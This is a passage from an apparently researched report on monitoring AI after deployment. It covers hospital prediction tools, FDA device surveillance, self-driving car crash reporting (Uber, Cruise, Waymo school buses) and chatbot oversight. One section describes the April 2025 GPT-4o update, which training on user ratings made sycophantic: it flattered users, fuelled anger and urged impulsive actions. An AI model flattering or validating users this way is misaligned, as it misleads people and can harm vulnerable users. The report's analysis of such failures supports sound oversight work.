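(1.64 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 300

cases from before the drop and another 300 from after it. (The 1.64 and 0.84 come from the normal curve, for the 5% and the 80%.) MetroHealth recorded about 147 cases a month in the 2026 study, so it could collect the second group in two months. A hospital with 10 cases a month would need two and a half years. Detecting a drop that affects only one group of patients would take longer still.

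Small hospitals could pool their results, but New York's bias audits show that pooled figures can hide a problem at one site. Epic is in a better position to compare hospitals if they share their data with it, but it would then be checking its own product again.

### Where the 9% figure comes from

Regulators could also require makers to monitor their products. A widely repeated figure suggests that few makers plan to. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) states that only 9% of AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have a plan for surveillance after deployment, and cites Dolin and colleagues. The review *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* also cites Dolin and colleagues and presents the figure as their finding.

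Dolin and colleagues took it from a 2024 review by Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*. Muralidharan's team read the public summaries of 692 AI devices that the FDA had authorised up to 2023, and in 62 of them (9.0%) found a prospective study to monitor the device after it went on sale.

The original finding is narrower than the version people repeat. A prospective study is only one way to monitor a product, and a company may have a plan that its public summary doesn't mention, so the share of devices with some kind of plan could be well above 9%. But a study described in a summary may never have been done. The review shows that the public can seldom find evidence of monitoring, much as Fehr and colleagues found for radiology products in Europe.

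The figure is also getting old. The FDA has now authorised 1,357 AI devices, almost twice as many as the review covered, according to *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, an August 2026 AuntMinnie article. Researchers found only three that had been tested before authorisation for whether they improved patients' health, the article reports. Some newer devices come with a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out how the maker may update the software. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a reported plan for only 16.7% of the 168 devices authorised in 2024. A maker needs some evidence from use to know when an update is due, though a plan for updates isn't the same as monitoring.

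Doctors and companies can also report individual failures to the FDA, though it is unclear how well its database of adverse events captures problems with AI (*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). Staff are especially unlikely to report an alert that never went off, since they may have no reason to suspect that the software should have warned them.

### A checklist drawn from problems in use

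A hospital trust in Nuneaton, England, has tried to turn the problems it found after launching AI tools into questions to answer before the next launch. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (Adesuyi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) draws mainly on two of the trust's projects: software already in use in the emergency department to detect fractures on X-rays, and a pilot of AI support for prostate scans.

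Each problem became a requirement in the checklist. Staff using the fracture software had not known what to do when they disagreed with it, so the checklist requires a defined procedure for disagreements. The prostate project had begun without evidence that the software worked on the trust's own patients, so the checklist requires a local test. Nobody had decided in advance what would make the trust switch a system off, so the checklist requires "stop rules".

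The finished checklist has 46 items in eight areas. The head of the clinical department that will use the system is supposed to complete it, with help from safety, nursing and IT staff, so it is still a self-assessment. But many items call for evidence. To complete the item on local testing properly, a hospital would have to do roughly what the Michigan researchers did, but before launch.

Adesuyi and colleagues then applied the checklist to the two projects as they stood at launch. Each item earned one point if the trust had met it and half a point if the trust had partly met it.

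| Area | Fracture software | Prostate software |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the system | 86% | 71% |
| Clinical safety and accountability | 86% | 71% |
| Local testing and performance | 67% | 50% |
| Staff training and human factors | 60% | 40% |
| Technical and operational integration | 80% | 60% |
| Data protection and ethics | 100% | 100% |
| Purchasing and liability | 80% | 80% |
| Monitoring and stop rules | 40% | 20% |

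The trust had finished everything on data protection, for which hospitals have established procedures and paperwork. It had done least on monitoring, which it arranged only after problems appeared. The fracture software's total score of 35 out of 46, or 76%, would hide its 40% for monitoring. Adesuyi and colleagues sensibly advise against using the percentages to decide whether a system is ready.

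The scores can't show that the checklist works. The checklist was bound to find gaps in the two projects because its designers had written many of the items about those gaps. Staff who knew the projects did the scoring, and nobody checked whether independent assessors would have agreed with them. Adesuyi and colleagues acknowledge these limits and plan to test the checklist on new projects.

Its method has an advantage over checklists that experts write from general principles, because a harm nobody had listed can be added once somebody notices it in use. This only works if the hospital is already checking for harms. The trust learned about disagreements between doctors and the fracture software because it had studied them during the launch. If a hospital had installed the first Epic model and never compared the alerts with its patients' diagnoses, it would not have known about the missed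 cases and could not have written an item about them.

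## Self-driving cars: safety self-assessments and mandatory crash reports

Since 2017 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has invited companies that build self-driving cars to publish assessments of their own safety, and since 2021 it has required them to report crashes. The crash reports have contributed to recalls, but they depend on operators to be candid and leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash.

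### The voluntary self-assessment

The self-assessment has 12 topics, and companies write what they like under each:

- system safety
- the roads and conditions the car can handle
- detecting and responding to objects and events
- reaching a safe state when something fails
- validation methods
- the interface between the car and people
- cybersecurity
- protecting occupants in a crash
- the car's behaviour after a crash
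- data recording
- consumer education and training
- federal, state and local laws

NHTSA introduced the safety self-assessment in its 2017 policy, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*. The paperwork for the policy describes the self-assessment as a chance for companies to "showcase their approach to safety" without revealing trade secrets. NHTSA estimates that each self-assessment takes 600 hours to prepare, and the agency doesn't evaluate or approve them.

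At first, only Waymo, Google's sister company, had published a self-assessment, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Companies’ Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments*. The campaign group compared the document to marketing. By late 2019 there were 16 self-assessments, although 62 companies had permits to test self-driving cars in California, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. A later count found 23 self-assessments and 66 permit holders. In FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*, an NTSB investigator calls some of the documents "quite detailed and technical" and others "marketing brochures".

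The index on NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* page now lists 26 companies, but not Tesla. NHTSA has removed broken links to nine other companies' documents, including Uber's.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. Software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before it hit her.

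The software didn't account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It also ignored an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, which made the woman's path harder to predict. Uber had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. A few months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked the video of this operator at work.

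Uber published its first safety self-assessment in November 2018, almost eight months after the Tempe crash. Nobody can know what Uber would have written before the crash, so the case is mainly an example of poor coverage.

The 12 topics might not have helped much anyway. One was detecting and responding to objects, but the guidance contained little on how to do it well. It only encouraged companies to consider whether monitoring the operator was "reasonable and appropriate".

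A more specific question might have revealed the problem, such as "What does the software do when a pedestrian crosses outside a crosswalk?" Somebody at Uber could have known the answer, because the company trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they routinely met them while the software was driving. After the crash, Uber changed the software, and in its own simulation the new version braked more than four seconds before the point of impact.

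The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the self-assessment compulsory for anyone testing on public roads and evaluate each one, including the plans for keeping operators attentive. This could have made a difference in Tempe, because an evaluator could have asked how often Uber checked its operators' videos, and Uber had no records of this. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) quotes NTSB member Jennifer Homendy as saying that NHTSA had put "technology advancement here before saving lives".

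Seven years later, the self-assessment is still voluntary. In 2026, NHTSA withdrew a proposal for a separate voluntary programme to evaluate self-driving vehicles, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026).

### The order to report crashes

In June 2021, NHTSA ordered 108 companies to report crashes (FreightWaves, *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*). They had to report serious crashes within a day (FleetOwner, *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting*, 2021).

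The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls the speed while the human driver has to keep watching the road. Companies must report a crash only if either system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) contains the current reporting deadlines, which took effect in June 2025.

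| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, if the self-driving car was the only vehicle or hit another vehicle or object | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

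The deadline runs from the day the company hears about the crash from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story, even if it hasn't verified the account. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost a company up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The 2025 amendment replaced the one-day deadline with the five-day one. It also exempted minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the self-driving car, and stopped requiring companies to file monthly reports when they had nothing to report.

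In May 2026, after a public consultation, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains the decision. Some people had asked for reports of near misses, and others for independent verification of companies' reports. NHTSA declined both requests, arguing that both would add to companies' work and that verification would delay urgent information. The order runs for three years from April 2025, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a regulation.

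The order's crash reports take much less time to write than the self-assessments. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year, including updates, at about two hours each. The total of 19,208 hours would be enough to write only 32 self-assessments. The reports also cover more of the industry. NHTSA expects them from 67 makers and operators of automated driving systems, while its index of self-assessments lists 26 companies.

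Crash reports can reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to list, as long as the failures end in a crash. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* reports that in May 2026 the agency began investigating 16 crashes, mostly in Dallas, of cars using Avride's software. The cars had moved into the path of other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped ones and hit objects that partly blocked the lane. The only reported injury was minor. No single crash would have attracted much attention, but 16 suggested a defect, and Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August. Waymo had recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 after a series of low-speed crashes into gates and chains.

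Reports on driver assistance are less complete because the cars mostly belong to private owners. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a manufacturer may never learn about a crash unless the car transmits data or the owner reports it. A company with good monitoring may therefore report more crashes than one with poor monitoring, even if its cars are safer.

### What Cruise left out

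Robotaxi operators usually have plenty of data about a crash, so the main question is whether they share it. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. Cruise hired a law firm, which later found that employees had tried to show officials the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, without telling them about the dragging. California's vehicle regulator, which said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision.

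The omission concealed that the robotaxi had moved off with a person underneath it, which was the part of the event that revealed most about the software. Another driver had caused the first impact, and even a good self-driving car might not have avoided hitting the woman. Moving off was the robotaxi's own error, and every car in the fleet could have repeated it.

Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over its crash reports. In November 2024 it also admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Unlike the voluntary self-assessment, the reporting requirement therefore had consequences for a company that broke it. But officials needed evidence from outside the written reports to discover what had happened. NHTSA says it compares reports with police records, news coverage and complaints. This should catch some omissions, though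 probably fewer when a crash has no witnesses.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past such buses. The robotaxis hit nobody, so the order did not require Waymo to report the incidents.

Waymo's account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had a feature meant to keep cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on because the software wrongly classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

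Waymo says its field monitoring detected the first known case of one of its robotaxis passing a stopped school bus, on 22 September, and that its engineers traced the cause in October after noticing that such cases had become more frequent. NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report from Atlanta, also about an incident on 22 September, in which a robotaxi drove around the front of a bus and past its stop arm while children were getting off. It opened an investigation on 17 October because of that report, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

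NHTSA had only that one report, but it reasoned that there had probably been others, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. The school district in Austin, Texas, soon confirmed this by documenting 19 incidents. In one, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was still crossing (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The district asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school. NHTSA's head of defects investigation emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

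Waymo installed new software between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It told NHTSA it knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault. The company says it believes the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

The district was less confident. Its lawyer, quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, wrote that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo's 5 November letter giving assurances about its software updates. Those five don't prove the fix failed, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November.

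However, the incidents continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. It said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total is not public and that the inquiry is not a finding against the company. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no school bus citations since March. Both statements could be true, because a car can break the law without getting a citation.

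Waymo was the first company to publish a self-assessment, in 2017. The form's 12 topics include obeying federal, state and local laws, so it covered the right subject. But the fault appeared with a software release eight years later, and even a careful and candid answer in 2017 could not have mentioned it. Waymo's monitoring found the fault within weeks. The news report and the school district mattered because they told the public and the regulator about it, and because the district kept counting after Waymo announced an update.

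### Exposure and the rule of three

Waymo did most of its driving after the fix, so even if most of the incidents came after it too, that alone would not show that the fix failed. At two million miles a week, Waymo's cars covered about 18 million miles between mid-September and 17 November 2025. Going by the company's published totals, they covered more than 100 million from then until the end of June 2026.

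Suppose the faulty software passed a stopped bus once every million miles and the update prevented four out of five of those incidents. There would have been 18 incidents before the update and at least 20 after it, even though the update removed most of the danger. These rates are invented, and a real comparison would need the number of buses the cars met, because school buses don't run in the holidays. A regulator could still reasonably decide that preventing four out of five violations isn't good enough.

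Exposure also determines how much comfort to take from a clean record. Suppose an event happens at an average rate of *r* per mile, and each event is independent of the others. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance at 5%:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* ≈ 3 and *r* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

Under the rule of three, one can be 95% confident after *n* miles without an event that the true rate is at most about 3 ÷ *n* per mile.

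For example, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that a self-driving car is no worse, a company would need

3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million ≈ 275 million miles

without a death, as Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016. Human drivers would have about three fatal accidents' worth of deaths over that distance, and only a 5% chance of none. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would take more than 27 years to cover it. If one death occurred along the way, the distance needed would rise to about 435 million miles.

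Checks before deployment miss rare harms for the same reason. The 12 known citations for passing school buses came from about 18 million miles of driving, or one for every 1.5 million miles. At that rate, a company that tested the software for a million miles on similar roads would have had about a 51% chance (e^(−1/1.5)) of never seeing the fault. After launch, the fleet covered a million miles every three or four days.

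Engineers can greatly improve their odds of finding a failure if they know what to look for. On a test track they can stage more encounters with a stopped school bus in a day than a car would normally have in months, and a simulator is faster still. But somebody has to think of the right test, just as with the items on a form. Waymo's engineers would have had to stage the specific situation in which the car's software calculated that the car was in the bus's way.

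Cars with a long safety record still need testing, because the record may come from older software. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, before the company released the software version that caused the trouble.

### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

Measuring harm per mile can also show that a system prevents harm. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the five areas where it has the most experience. By June 2026 its cars had driven about 271 million miles there without a human driver. They had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death, and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

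The percentages correspond to 55 fewer serious crashes and 357 fewer airbag crashes. These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes over the same distance, while Waymo's cars had about three. With so few crashes, chance alone could have kept the count low, but even if Waymo's long-run average for that distance were nearly nine, the reduction would still be about 85%.

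Waymo's June update says the company counts crashes regardless of who was at fault (Waymo, 2026), which guards against a company blaming every crash on somebody else. According to Waymo's summary, an earlier study of 56.7 million miles, accepted by a research journal, found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

The company's 271 million miles are close to the 275 million in the calculation above, but they don't yet prove that its cars have a lower death rate. The calculation assumes no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The 1.09 figure also covers all American roads, whereas Waymo drives mainly in a few cities. The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger because they are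 more common than deaths.

*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. One reason for caution is that Waymo supplies the mileage and chooses the methods. Outsiders can compare its crash count with the reports that NHTSA publishes, but NHTSA doesn't collect miles driven. The results also depend on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. The average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so a sober driver in a new car would be a harder standard to beat.

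Another difficulty is that people don't report many minor crashes to the police, while a robotaxi company has to report most of its own. This makes robotaxis look worse in comparisons of minor crashes, but it should matter less for airbag deployments and serious injuries. These problems are unlikely to account for a gap of 95%. They are a better reason to want independent figures than to conclude that Waymo's cars are no safer than human drivers.

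Waymo's results may not apply to other companies, and they don't excuse particular defects. A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone doesn't appear in the crash statistics. The fleet can therefore have an excellent crash record while putting children at risk in one situation, and only monitoring that covers traffic violations as well as crashes will detect the problem.

For most other companies, the public can't make the comparison. Avride responded to NHTSA's investigation by saying that its incidents had become steadily less frequent relative to its mileage. That may be true, but nobody can check it from the public crash reports. Several commenters on the order in 2026 wanted more data, including mileage. NHTSA replied that the order is an "early-warning mechanism" and not a way to compare technologies, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates a company.

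Crash counts are enough for finding defects, since a cluster of similar crashes deserves attention whatever the mileage, but deciding whether self-driving cars are making roads safer, or whether one company is much more dangerous than another, also requires knowing how far the cars drive. NHTSA may need to return to the question of mileage soon, because the White House budget office (OMB) lists a planned rule on assessing automated driving systems, for which NHTSA would identify ways to track their safety after launch. Unless companies have to disclose their mileage, the agency won't be able to turn crash counts into rates.

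## Chatbots: company self-reports, release checks and harms found in use

A robotaxi company usually knows when one of its cars has hit somebody, but a chatbot company sees only the conversation and may never learn that a user was harmed afterwards. It also can't list in advance everything people will use a chatbot for. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that most standards for managing AI risks predate general-purpose models, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

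### The Hiroshima questionnaire

In 2023 the G7 countries drew up a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, through talks known as the Hiroshima AI Process. Since February 2025, developers have been able to complete a questionnaire about how they follow the code. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes their answers in full.

The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has seven sections with 39 questions, nearly all of which call for a written answer. The questions cover relevant topics, including how the company identifies incidents, misuse and emerging risks throughout a system's life and how it deals with them after release.

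But the questions cover procedures rather than results. A company could describe its monitoring at length without mentioning any problem it found. No question requires the number of incidents or people affected. All four questions in the last section, on benefits to society, include a request for examples, but none of the questions about incidents does.

Companies confirm that their answers are truthful to the best of their knowledge. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that the links work, but they don't "assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD can remove a company from its public list for giving inaccurate information or acting differently from what it reported, but someone else would probably have to discover the discrepancy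 first.

In September 2025 the OECD (2025) nevertheless concluded from the first reports that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. Unverified answers show only that the developers say they are taking such steps.

Participation is growing slowly. Twenty organisations had reported by June 2025 and 25 by May 2026, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The OECD (2026) launched a second version of the questionnaire on 28 May. It mixes multiple-choice questions with written answers and has different questions for companies that build models and companies that use them. These changes should attract smaller firms, though multiple-choice answers will usually give less information than written ones. By the launch, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon were among the organisations that had pledged to complete the new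 version. Anthropic and Google, which both took part in the first round, were not on the list of pledges but could still report.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), dated 15 April, contains the company's answers to the first version. OpenAI wrote that it monitors its models for unexpected behaviour after release, uses incident reports, and has a form for users to report odd responses. It listed risks that get particular attention, including misuse, false information, bias and privacy. The list, which the company presented as incomplete, did not include flattery or emotional dependence. The company also wrote that some risks are hard to quantify "and we lean on expert judgment".

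### What safety frameworks promise about new risks

Some developers also publish safety frameworks, policies on how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Twelve companies have published one since promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the framework contains nothing on a criterion, and 100% means it could hardly be better.

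The median company scored 18% overall. Most did even worse on finding and dealing with new risks after release.

| Company | Overall score | New risks after release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 5% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 63% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 5% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 5% |
| Magic | 11% | 0% |
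| Naver | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 25% |

The right-hand column averages two criteria. The first requires a company to commit to a post-release process explicitly for identifying new kinds of risk or new ways in which a known kind could arise. Meta earned 50% because it describes periodic workshops and exercises for thinking through threats, but not how often they take place. xAI earned 10%. It plans to observe how people use its models, but apparently only to look for risks it has already listed. A company that watches its users closely can therefore still score close to zero on this criterion. The second criterion is whether the company has a way to add a newly discovered risk to its later assessments, and Meta earned 75% on it.

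Finding new risks makes almost no difference to a company's overall score. The two criteria together count for 10% of the part on monitoring, which is half of one of four equally weighted areas:

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 1.25% of the total.

This is how Anthropic could come first overall with only 5% in the right-hand column. (Stelling and her co-authors did the work at SaferAI, an organisation that helped G42 write its framework. They also scored Anthropic's framework before the company replaced it in February 2026.)

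The scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. OpenAI scored 10%, yet it has published some of the industry's most detailed monitoring results. Meta's 63% doesn't show that its workshops have found anything. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Meta got a D- for "current harms", below OpenAI's C and Anthropic's B-.

Those grades don't independently measure harm either. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute's seven reviewers relied largely on public documents and reporting, plus a questionnaire that only five of the nine companies completed. The institute also campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI.

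A framework written for catastrophes may not cover the harms chatbot users are most likely to experience. OpenAI's framework includes a risk only if it meets several conditions, one of which is that the harm is "instantaneous or irremediable". Emotional dependence that develops over months may well not meet that condition. In an earlier version, OpenAI committed to a dedicated effort to find and add new categories of risk, and conceded that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the current version.

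These omissions matter more now that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. If the framework doesn't commit the developer to looking for new risks, failing to look for them doesn't violate it.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic, or inclined to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that, besides flattering users, the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions.

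The fault arose during a stage of training that rates the model's responses and makes it more likely to write the kind that rate well. The ratings combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

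Before the release, OpenAI checked the model in four ways:

- **Standard tests** measured skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as the model's personality. The results generally looked good.
- **Safety tests** dealt mostly with malicious users, and also with questions on subjects such as suicide and health.
- **Hands-on testing** by experienced staff produced a vague warning. Some of them thought the model "felt" slightly off.
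- **A trial with a small number of users** went well, and the users seemed to like the new model.

The user trial was badly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just used such ratings to train the model. A model that had learned to please users should therefore do well in the trial.

No test measured flattery, even though OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk for some time and the company's published guidelines for model behavior discourage flattery. Other staff were researching emotional reliance on chatbots, but that research wasn't yet part of the release process.

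OpenAI went ahead because of the good results from the user trial, which it later called "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had shown that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

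Of the four steps to detecting a harm, the first failed because no test covered flattery. The second partly succeeded, since the testers noticed that something had changed but did not identify what. They then reported it, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone hid a problem. The last step failed because managers gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' unease. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had told the OECD that it relied on expert judgement where risks are hard to quantify.

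The two failures are connected. A test for flattery would have given the testers a score to compare with the trial results, and managers might have found the testers' doubts harder to dismiss.

The model's behaviour changed, and OpenAI withdrew the update. It is unknown whether the update hurt anyone. The company's account includes no count of harmful conversations, and outsiders can't check its explanation of why the behaviour changed.

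In about three days, monitoring and user feedback exposed a fault that all the earlier checks had missed. But this fault was easy to detect because the change was sudden and ordinary users could notice the flattery. A slower change, or one that affected only a few vulnerable people, could have lasted much longer. OpenAI had also not announced the update in advance, because it expected its effect to be subtle, so outside researchers had little reason to look for it.

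OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations. The company had realised that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of a year earlier. Even a questionnaire that OpenAI completed accurately in 2024 could have been out of date by the spring of 2025.

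### How many users are in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the percentages of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
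|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Adding the rows would count some people twice, because one user can show several of these signs. The total is between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and 2.96 million, if they don't overlap at all.

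The weekly figures can't be converted into yearly ones either. The number of people who showed signs of suicidal planning over a year could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same 1.2 million people did so every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people every week. OpenAI has not published the figures that would narrow the range.

ChatGPT may not have harmed any of these people. Many would have been in distress anyway, and some may have found the conversation helpful. The third row comes closest to describing an effect of the product because it concerns attachment to ChatGPT itself, but OpenAI still counted signs in conversations, not damage to people's lives. To show that the chatbot harms people, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, or follow the same people over time.

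### Why small errors matter for rare events

OpenAI warns that its estimates could change substantially as its methods improve. When a condition is rare, nearly everyone the software checks doesn't have it, so even a tiny false-alarm rate can produce more false cases than real ones.

Suppose that a share *p* of users really show signs of psychosis or mania. The software detects a share *s* of them and wrongly flags a share *e* of everyone else. The share of all users whom it flags is then

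*f* = *s* × *p* + *e* × (1 − *p*),

and solving for the true share gives

*p* = (*f* − *e*) ÷ (*s* − *e*).

Suppose the software flags 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, and detects 90% of real cases. If it never raises a false alarm, the true share is 0.078%, or about 620,000 people. If it wrongly flags just five in every 10,000 unaffected users, the true share is 0.022%, or about 180,000 people. In that case, roughly seven in ten flagged users are false alarms, and the 0.07% figure is about three times the true share.

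The estimate could instead be too low. If the software raised no false alarms but missed half of the real cases, the true number would be about 1.1 million. Software also cannot detect distress that users never express in their messages.

These error rates are invented. OpenAI didn't publish its own with the estimates or explain whether it had corrected for them, though it acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. The numbers in the table are best read as rough indications of scale. They are still useful, because even a third of 560,000 people would justify a lot of work on how the chatbot responds to them.

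### Did the chatbot's replies improve?

OpenAI published the estimates with results for an updated version of GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 clinicians had helped the company by writing ideal answers, rating responses or giving advice.

In automated tests on difficult conversations, the share of responses that met OpenAI's standards rose from 27% with an older model to 92% with a new one for psychosis and similar emergencies, from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, of 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses. The automated tests used a different older model for comparison, which may explain some of the gap. The clinicians' ratings are still the better evidence, because OpenAI wrote the standards, trained the model to meet them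 and designed the automated tests around them. But the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable.

OpenAI also estimates that the rate of substandard responses in ordinary use fell by 65% for conversations about suicide and self-harm. It did not publish the rate before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell how many people still receive such responses. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million users had one such conversation a week, 42,000 people a week would still receive a substandard response in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

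Like the hospital trust in Nuneaton, OpenAI has turned problems it found through monitoring into items to check before the next release. It said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes the new tests. The company deliberately built them from cases that its existing models handled badly, so the high failure rates don't apply to ordinary conversations.

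### Analysing conversations without reading them

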